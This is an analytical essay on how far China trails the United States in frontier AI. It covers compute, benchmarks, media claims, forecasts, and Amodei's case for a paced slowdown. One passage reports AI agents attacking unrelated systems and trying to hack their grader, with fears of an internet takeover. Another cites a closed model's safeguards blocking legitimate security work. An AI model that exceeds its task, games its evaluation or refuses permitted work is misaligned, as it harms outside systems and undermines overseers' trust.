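Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Journal du Net. Each chip is about as powerful as 2.5 H100s, so together they match about 9,500 H100s. Mistral hasn't said how long the training took, but if the chips ran at 35% of their peak speed, they could do about 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. That would be more than the rough estimate of the compute used to train MiniMax M4, which scores far higher than Large 4. At the same rate, training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take almost a year.

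IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that Mistral trained the model in its own European data centres and plans to have one gigawatt of capacity by 2030. That is about 3% of the AI data centre capacity the world already had in 2025, which Stanford HAI puts at 29.6 gigawatts. Mistral's nearer-term plans are smaller. IntuitionLabs' *Mistral Large 3* (2025), a consulting firm's guide, mentions 13,800 newer Nvidia chips near Paris and a €1.2 billion deal in Sweden. The chips near Paris would equal about 35,000 H100s, just over 1% of ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese companies.

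The European Union has larger plans. In November 2026, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories" (large computing centres) for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported. That averages a little over €4 billion each. She also said Europe needed at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological independence. Europe's position will depend on when the gigafactories open and whether developers get enough chips in one place for a large training run, which matters more than the number of sites.

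South Korea could get more chips sooner. In October 2025, Nvidia said it would supply more than 260,000 Blackwell chips to the government and the country's largest companies. These would equal about 650,000 H100s, nearly a quarter of ChinaTalk's estimate for China. But much of this capacity is meant for factories, cars and robots, and the deliveries will take years.

The Gulf's place in AI depends on who uses the chips installed there. In 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI and Oracle are to operate a one-gigawatt cluster. That November, the US Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy up to 35,000 top Nvidia chips each. If American companies use most of the capacity, the Gulf will have a large share of the world's computing power without having built a frontier model. The United States could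 also refuse further licences.

### Influence without a frontier model

Some countries with no frontier model can still affect how quickly the leaders progress. Taiwan is the clearest example because one of its companies, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. A long interruption to TSMC's production would slow American developers more than any rival's model could.

The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips. Dutch export controls keep these machines out of China, which is one reason Huawei's manufacturer struggles to match TSMC. ASML has also invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, according to IntuitionLabs. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which is Huawei's main bottleneck.

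ASML and TSMC depend on American technology and customers, so their governments can't easily use them as leverage against the United States. The Dutch and South Korean governments can more easily join American restrictions on China than get better access to American models in return.

Countries can also matter by testing models, as Britain and Japan do through institutes that give their governments independent evidence about foreign models. But the institutes rely on developers for access to closed models, and an American company could withdraw that access.

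CEPA, a think tank in Washington, argues that a country can lead in using AI without leading in building it. Its example is Ukraine, where drones that steer themselves through Russian jamming have raised the success rate of strikes from as low as 20% to as high as 80%. These figures look like the worst and best cases, so the typical improvement is probably smaller. The example still supports the argument, because a drone that has lost its radio link has to run its AI on board. A small, reliable model is more useful for that than a frontier model in a distant data centre.

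### What missing scores mean

A country without a score may still have competitive models. South Korea doesn't appear in Epoch's ECI data, but four of its companies had competitive models on another index in the same month. The Emirati results stop at May 2024, also because of a lack of testing. The Technology Innovation Institute has released newer Falcon models since then.

Language and business strategy explain some of the other gaps. Our World in Data, which uses Epoch's list of models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, says that Epoch searched non-English media, focusing particularly on Chinese sources, so a model announced only in Japanese or Russian is probably easier to miss. Cohere sells private systems to companies that will test them on their own documents, so it has less reason to seek high public rankings.

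A lack of public evidence is a stronger reason to doubt that a country has a secret frontier model than to doubt that it has a weaker one. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, and few organisations outside the United States and China have that many in one place. Large chip purchases usually leave traces in customs records, export licences or company announcements. India and Japan are therefore very unlikely to have an unnoticed model at the American level, but it is quite possible that either has one as good as Medium 3.5 that no well-known tester has scored.

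Russia is harder to judge. Sanctions restrict its access to advanced chips, which makes a frontier model unlikely, but they also push buyers to smuggle chips that ordinary trade records don't show. Sber and Yandex publish mostly in Russian, and Western testers have little commercial reason to evaluate models their customers can't buy. Independent testing of the open-weight models Russian companies have released would show more about the country's position than its absence from the rankings does.

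## Checking headlines and expert estimates against the record

Between January 2025 and December 2026, headlines went from China having caught up to China perhaps falling nine months behind, changing direction several times. Estimates based on broad tests moved much less and mostly put the lag at four to eight months. The headlines swung mainly because they relied on different measures.

### Two years of estimates

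When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment. 80,000 Hours recalls that everyone was suddenly saying China had caught up, because R1 came close to the best American models and had supposedly cost little to train. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote that month that DeepSeek had come close in some respects, but that many claims about its threat to American leadership were "greatly overstated". Epoch AI's figures support him, showing that China's lag behind the United States averaged seven months up to the end of 2025 and was never shorter than four.

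In April 2026, Stanford HAI announced that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". Business Today repeated the phrase and the 2.7% American lead behind it, but didn't mention that the lead was measured by user votes on Arena. The claim was fair for those votes, since models from the two countries had traded first place several times since early 2025, but it was wrong about general ability when it came out. At the end of April, the best open Chinese model was more than five months behind on the ECI, and CAISI put DeepSeek's newest model eight months behind.

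Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* also relied mainly on Arena. It appeared just after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. K3 ranked first in Arena for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 for text, and its price was 40% lower, but Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.8 as its flagship in June.

Some better evidence for Axios' claim came a few days later. Artificial Analysis tested K3 on AA-Briefcase, its private benchmark of office work. K3 came second with a rating of 1,543, behind Claude Fable 5 (1,574) and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (1,501). On the usual Elo scale, judges would prefer Fable 5's work to K3's only about 54% of the time.

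So K3 was at the frontier in some kinds of work, but it was four to five months behind on the ECI and far behind in hacking. It placed third on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out, according to News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026), but by September it had fallen to ninth on one widely cited ranking. Axios had warned that GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 could restore some of the American lead, and that warning proved more accurate than the article's headline.

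In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the gap between US and Chinese AI had fallen to around 3%, the lowest on record. The figure came from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service for investors. It is based on a single benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. Bloomberg Intelligence had put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

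The arithmetic is right, but a percentage like this is a poor measure of the size of a lead. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so DeepSeek did 14% worse by points lost. By Bloomberg Intelligence's method, the gap on the Artificial Analysis index grew from 5% in August to 21% in late October and 28% in early December, mostly because the index had changed. China Daily didn't name the test, LiveBench, or mention that only three of its top 15 models were Chinese.

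By November the headlines were about a widening gap. Tom's Hardware cited Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and suggested that chip rules and defences against distillation could increase the lag to nine months. This is a forecast, and nobody has yet measured a nine-month lag between the two countries' newest models. The gap is probably widening, though, because the American lead on the Artificial Analysis index kept growing after the October revision.

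Some Chinese commentators agree. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), the AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) notes that the index's top ten no longer includes a Chinese model. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth under the previous version to 12th. Qi thinks the revision exposed weaknesses that older benchmarks had missed. He also suspects that American companies are pulling ahead because their models increasingly help to build the next ones.

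### Forecasts that can now be scored

Soon after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei told ChinaTalk that the United States had three to five companies able to build models at or near the frontier, and China had one. He said that whether the Chinese company stayed there would depend on how many chips it could get. His count for China soon looked too low, since Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba have all come about as close to the frontier as DeepSeek. His claim about chips is harder to judge, because Chinese developers did get many more of them, by smuggling them and by renting them abroad.

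In June 2025, two experts writing in *Foreign Affairs* said the gap was narrowing fast and the United States should prepare for the possibility of losing, according to Semafor's *US should prepare for possibility of losing AI race to China* (2025). Eighteen months later, American companies are still ahead. But that is little evidence against the experts' view, because they gave no date and only advised preparing for a possible loss.

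In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that America's tenfold advantage in computing power gave it a lead of one to two years. It argued that China could keep the gap that small by smuggling chips and copying American advances, and would otherwise be four or five years behind. The lag measured in 2026 was about half a year, so the forecast underestimated how closely Chinese developers could follow.

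Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind. In Epoch AI's data, the longest gap since 2023 was 14 months, and the averages for 2026 are four to six months. Zhang therefore overstated the earlier gap and understated the current one, which makes China's progress look several times faster than it was.

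Z.ai's Jie Tang forecast that China would match Claude Mythos before the end of 2026. With a few weeks left, he is partly right. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks, but no Chinese model in Epoch's published data has reached Mythos Preview's estimated level of general ability. scaling01 made a more precise forecast, that Moonshot would reach 161 on the ECI on 23 December 2026. Few forecasts in this debate name both a measure and a date, and only those that do can be clearly proved wrong.

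### Numbers that get mistaken for frontier ability

People often support claims about which country leads in AI with figures that measure something else. Most of the figures below are Stanford HAI's, as reported by Business Today. The electricity comparison is from Qian.

| Indicator | China | United States | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% of the world total | 7.6% | Published research |
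| Citations of AI papers | 20.6% | 12.6% | Influence of published research |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | About 74% | About 12% | Legal claims to inventions |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | Less than $14.3 billion disclosed | $285.9 billion | Money from private investors |
| Industrial robots | Most new installations | Fewer | Factory automation |
| Electricity generated | About twice the American total | About half the Chinese total | Power for the whole economy |

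Counts of papers and patents leave out what companies keep secret and include minor work along with important work. The United States still leads in high-impact patents. In 2024 it also had 46 of the 100 most-cited AI papers to China's 41, although its count had fallen from 64 in 2021.

**Investment.** The twentyfold figure overstates the American advantage, because Stanford's figure for China leaves out much of the money that comes through state-backed funds. The figures also go out of date quickly. DeepSeek's funding round in October 2026 was reportedly about as large as all the private investment China disclosed for 2025. Investment pays for chips and staff, so it is a better guide to future models than to current ones.

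Kimi K3 was much cheaper than its American rivals by some measures and more expensive by others. AP's *Chinese AI Model Takes U.S. by Surprise* (2026) reported that Bank of America analysts put its price at half that of GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 used more tokens than most models. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* reported that a task cost about $0.94 across the whole Artificial Analysis index, about the same as with GPT-5.6 Sol and half as much as with Opus 4.8. On AA-Briefcase, where K3 took nearly an hour per task, it cost more than Opus 4.8. The cost per task is more useful to a buyer than the list price, which mainly reflects what a company decides to charge.

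**Downloads and usage.** DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model in the 30 days to early October on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. Its usage was about 85 trillion tokens, according to China Daily, which also lists models from Z.ai, Tencent and Xiaomi in the top ten. These models are popular partly because they are cheap. OpenRouter's figures leave out people who go directly to OpenAI or Anthropic. Among consumer apps, 80,000 Hours reports that ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. Downloads of open weights are no better as a measure of who leads, because closed models can't be downloaded.

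Townhall's *America Won’t Win the AI Race by Closing Itself Off* (2026) combines several of these indicators to argue for more American open models. It cites Georgia Tech research that open models start at about 90% of closed models' performance, close the rest of the gap in 13 weeks, and cost about an eighth as much. Epoch's strict estimate of the open-weight lag is twice as long, about six months, but even with that lag a cheap model may be the better purchase for most work.

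**Robots and electricity.** The number of robots in China reflects how automated its factories are, and a robot can weld car doors without a language model. Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that China generates less electricity per person than the United States.

Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher, questions whether there is a single lead to measure. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, he says the US leads on any task that users can do only with an American model. By the same rule, China leads on tasks that need both a fairly strong model and the freedom to run it without the developer's permission. In an example from Townhall, the security team responding to a cyberattack on Hugging Face used an open model because a closed model's safeguards blocked it from processing more than 17,000 records of the attackers'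 actions. Webster's point matters for buyers, but the question of who can build the most capable model remains.

### Who is speaking

American officials describe the lead as safe or fragile depending on what they are arguing for. In clips played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) in June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially", while Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the United States must not lose the "AI arms race". A month later, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science council, used Kimi K3's Arena result to argue against state regulation and against requiring approval for frontier models. He has also said the United States is only six to nine months ahead. That is close to the measured estimate, so an official's figure can be accurate even when he has an obvious aim.

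Officials' actions are also evidence of how worried they are. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that the Trump administration was open to selling China H200 chips and had held off on sanctions against distillers. One reason is that China could respond by restricting rare earths, which American weapons makers need. If the administration thought the next few months of AI would decide everything, it would probably accept more of that risk.

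Among American developers, Anthropic has argued most consistently for tighter export controls, which would also hurt its Chinese competitors. In January 2025, Amodei played down the threat from DeepSeek and said its success made chip controls more important. In its essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic wrote that action against chip smuggling and distillation might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". Amodei might be right each time, but he drew the same conclusion from a weak rival as from strong ones, so his support for controls is weak evidence of how large the gap is.

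Chinese state media have an interest in showing that export controls failed. Global Times' *Behind the open-source fight, China has already found solid footing* describes Chinese models as going "toe-to-toe" with those of Anthropic and OpenAI and says the controls haven't stopped them, but gives no test results. China Daily's article is better than its headline because it also quotes Chinese experts on what their country lacks. Yu Xiaohui, former head of the state research institute CAICT, cites weaknesses in difficult reasoning, tool use and original innovation.

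Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly said that copying Claude would at best help ByteDance keep closing the gap and would hardly let it overtake. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* bases this account on a Chinese outlet's paraphrase of an internal meeting. Zhang had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic in front of his staff, though he may have wanted to avoid trouble with Washington.

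Investors can profit from a dramatic story in either direction. Banyan Hill's *The Nvidia Scandal Could Help America Win the AI Race*, from an investment newsletter, says America's advantage may be larger than anyone realised. It relies mainly on the revised Artificial Analysis index, but acknowledges that the revision doesn't mean Chinese AI got worse. Robert Lea, the analyst behind Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% estimate, was more careful than many who quoted him, warning that rankings shift and that the Chinese AI industry might not make a profit until 2030.

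### Amodei's argument that the lead limits a slowdown

If the United States is far ahead of China, it can require months of safety testing without losing its lead. If its lead is small, opponents of almost any new rule can say that the delay is too risky. Estimates of the lead also affect how strictly officials control chips, whether companies build products on Chinese models, and how much investors will pay for shares in American developers.

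In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons to slow down. The first is that AI has improved far faster since about the summer, because models increasingly help to build their successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He fears that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it to make the models safer.

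His plan has three steps:

1. Developers give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Anthropic has committed to this whatever its rivals do.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

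The lead matters most in the second step. Amodei writes that "pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead that US companies have", because Chinese projects that hadn't slowed would otherwise pull ahead, which he believes would be a grave danger to the world. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible and recommends keeping advanced chips from China, cracking down on smuggling and stopping unauthorised distillation. In a passage quoted by Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), he says these measures together could widen the lead significantly over three to five years.

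If China's speed doesn't depend on America's, the United States can delay its own progress by no more than its lead before China catches up, however gently it slows down. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and slows to half speed. After 12 months it has made six months of progress and China has made 12, so they are level, and the United States has delayed its own progress by six months. If it stopped completely, China would draw level after six months, and the delay would again be six months. On current estimates, Amodei could therefore get only about half of the shortest delay he hopes for.

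But China's speed probably does depend on America's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses an Institute for Progress estimate that America's 16-fold advantage in computing power should give it a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets China recover about half of that lead. Chinese developers also save money by waiting for training data and practice environments to get cheaper, and by using methods that American companies have already proved. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to build on.

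Suppose Chinese progress slowed by half a month for every month that American progress slowed. A lead of six and a half months would then allow a delay of 13 months. If the United States instead blocked distillation completely, its lead might eventually grow to 13 months, but Chinese progress would then depend much less on American progress, so the possible delay would still be about 13 months. These figures are rough because there is little evidence on how much distillation helps, but they suggest that the United States could slow down for about a year without first building a much larger lead.

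The effect also depends on the type of slowdown. ChinaTalk expects limits on American companies' computing power, or on their use of AI for research, to shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. If companies only delayed releasing finished models, the true gap might stay the same or even grow, because they would keep improving their models internally while Chinese developers had fewer new ones to learn from.

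Amodei's critics also dispute his premise. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which abilities China would lead in, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also sees a contradiction, because if AI might escape human control, America can't assume that it would control the AI it built first. Amodei could reply that this risk is why he wants to slow down, but he still needs to explain how a lead in models becomes power.

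President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*.

### Qian's reply that no lead would feel large enough

Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Several told her that stricter controls would make the United States comfortable enough to slow down. She concludes from their policies that they want the lead to be as large as possible. China has consistently trailed in tests for the past year, yet people still describe it as catching up or about to win. She argues that unless Americans deal with this anxiety, "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

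She attributes the anxiety to six beliefs about Chinese advantages, three in inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data) and three in outcomes (commercial success, the use of open-weight models, and diffusion, meaning how widely an economy puts AI to use). She thinks many of these aren't critical to frontier progress.

**Talent.** Few Chinese researchers leave American institutions, and they made up 35.7% of top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. But Qian's figures exclude graduates who never leave China. More than half of the world's top AI researchers did their undergraduate degrees there, and 80,000 Hours says more and more of them are staying to work. The number of top researchers in China could therefore grow even if none return from abroad, though probably not fast enough to matter during a slowdown of a year or so.

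**Electricity.** Qian is right that spare power matters little for as long as China is short of advanced chips.

Qian disputes the claim that China's surveillance system gives its developers a data advantage. She argues that developers in both countries pretrain on largely the same internet text, and that raw data is of little use in post-training, where more of the gains now come from. She cites SemiAnalysis, which estimates that post-training used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and projects that it will use 55% by late 2026. Chinese developers still buy specialised data for post-training, which suggests that they are short of it.

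**Commercial success.** Chinese AI companies still earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic, so this belief has little support.

**Open-weight models.** China does have an advantage here, as the OpenRouter figures show. But wide use of its models doesn't make them more capable.

The most disputed belief is about **diffusion**, or how widely AI is put to use. Former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd said in October that China was many steps ahead in putting AI to use. A *Foreign Affairs* essay, summarised in Russian by Minval Politika, argues the opposite. American companies use cloud computing more than twice as much as Chinese ones, and the American market for business software is about ten times as large. When small Chinese hospitals tried to adopt DeepSeek, they lacked the computer systems to collect the data it needed. Even if Rudd is right, slower progress at the frontier wouldn't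 stop American companies from making better use of the models they already have.

Most of the six beliefs are therefore poor reasons to reject a slowdown. Qian's larger claim, that no lead would feel large enough, is harder to establish because it is a prediction about psychology and much of her evidence comes from conversations in Washington. The anxiety also had some basis in test results, because in August the best Chinese models were only three points behind on the Artificial Analysis index.

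Amodei asks for the largest lead possible, but his argument also implies how large a lead is needed. If he wants an extra year or two and China wouldn't slow down at all, the United States needs a lead of one to two years, the same 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to lock in. If China would slow down partly, a smaller lead would be enough. Neither Amodei nor Anthropic has promised to support a slowdown of a given length once the lead reaches a given size. Such a promise would be the best answer to Qian, because people could later check whether Amodei and Anthropic kept it.
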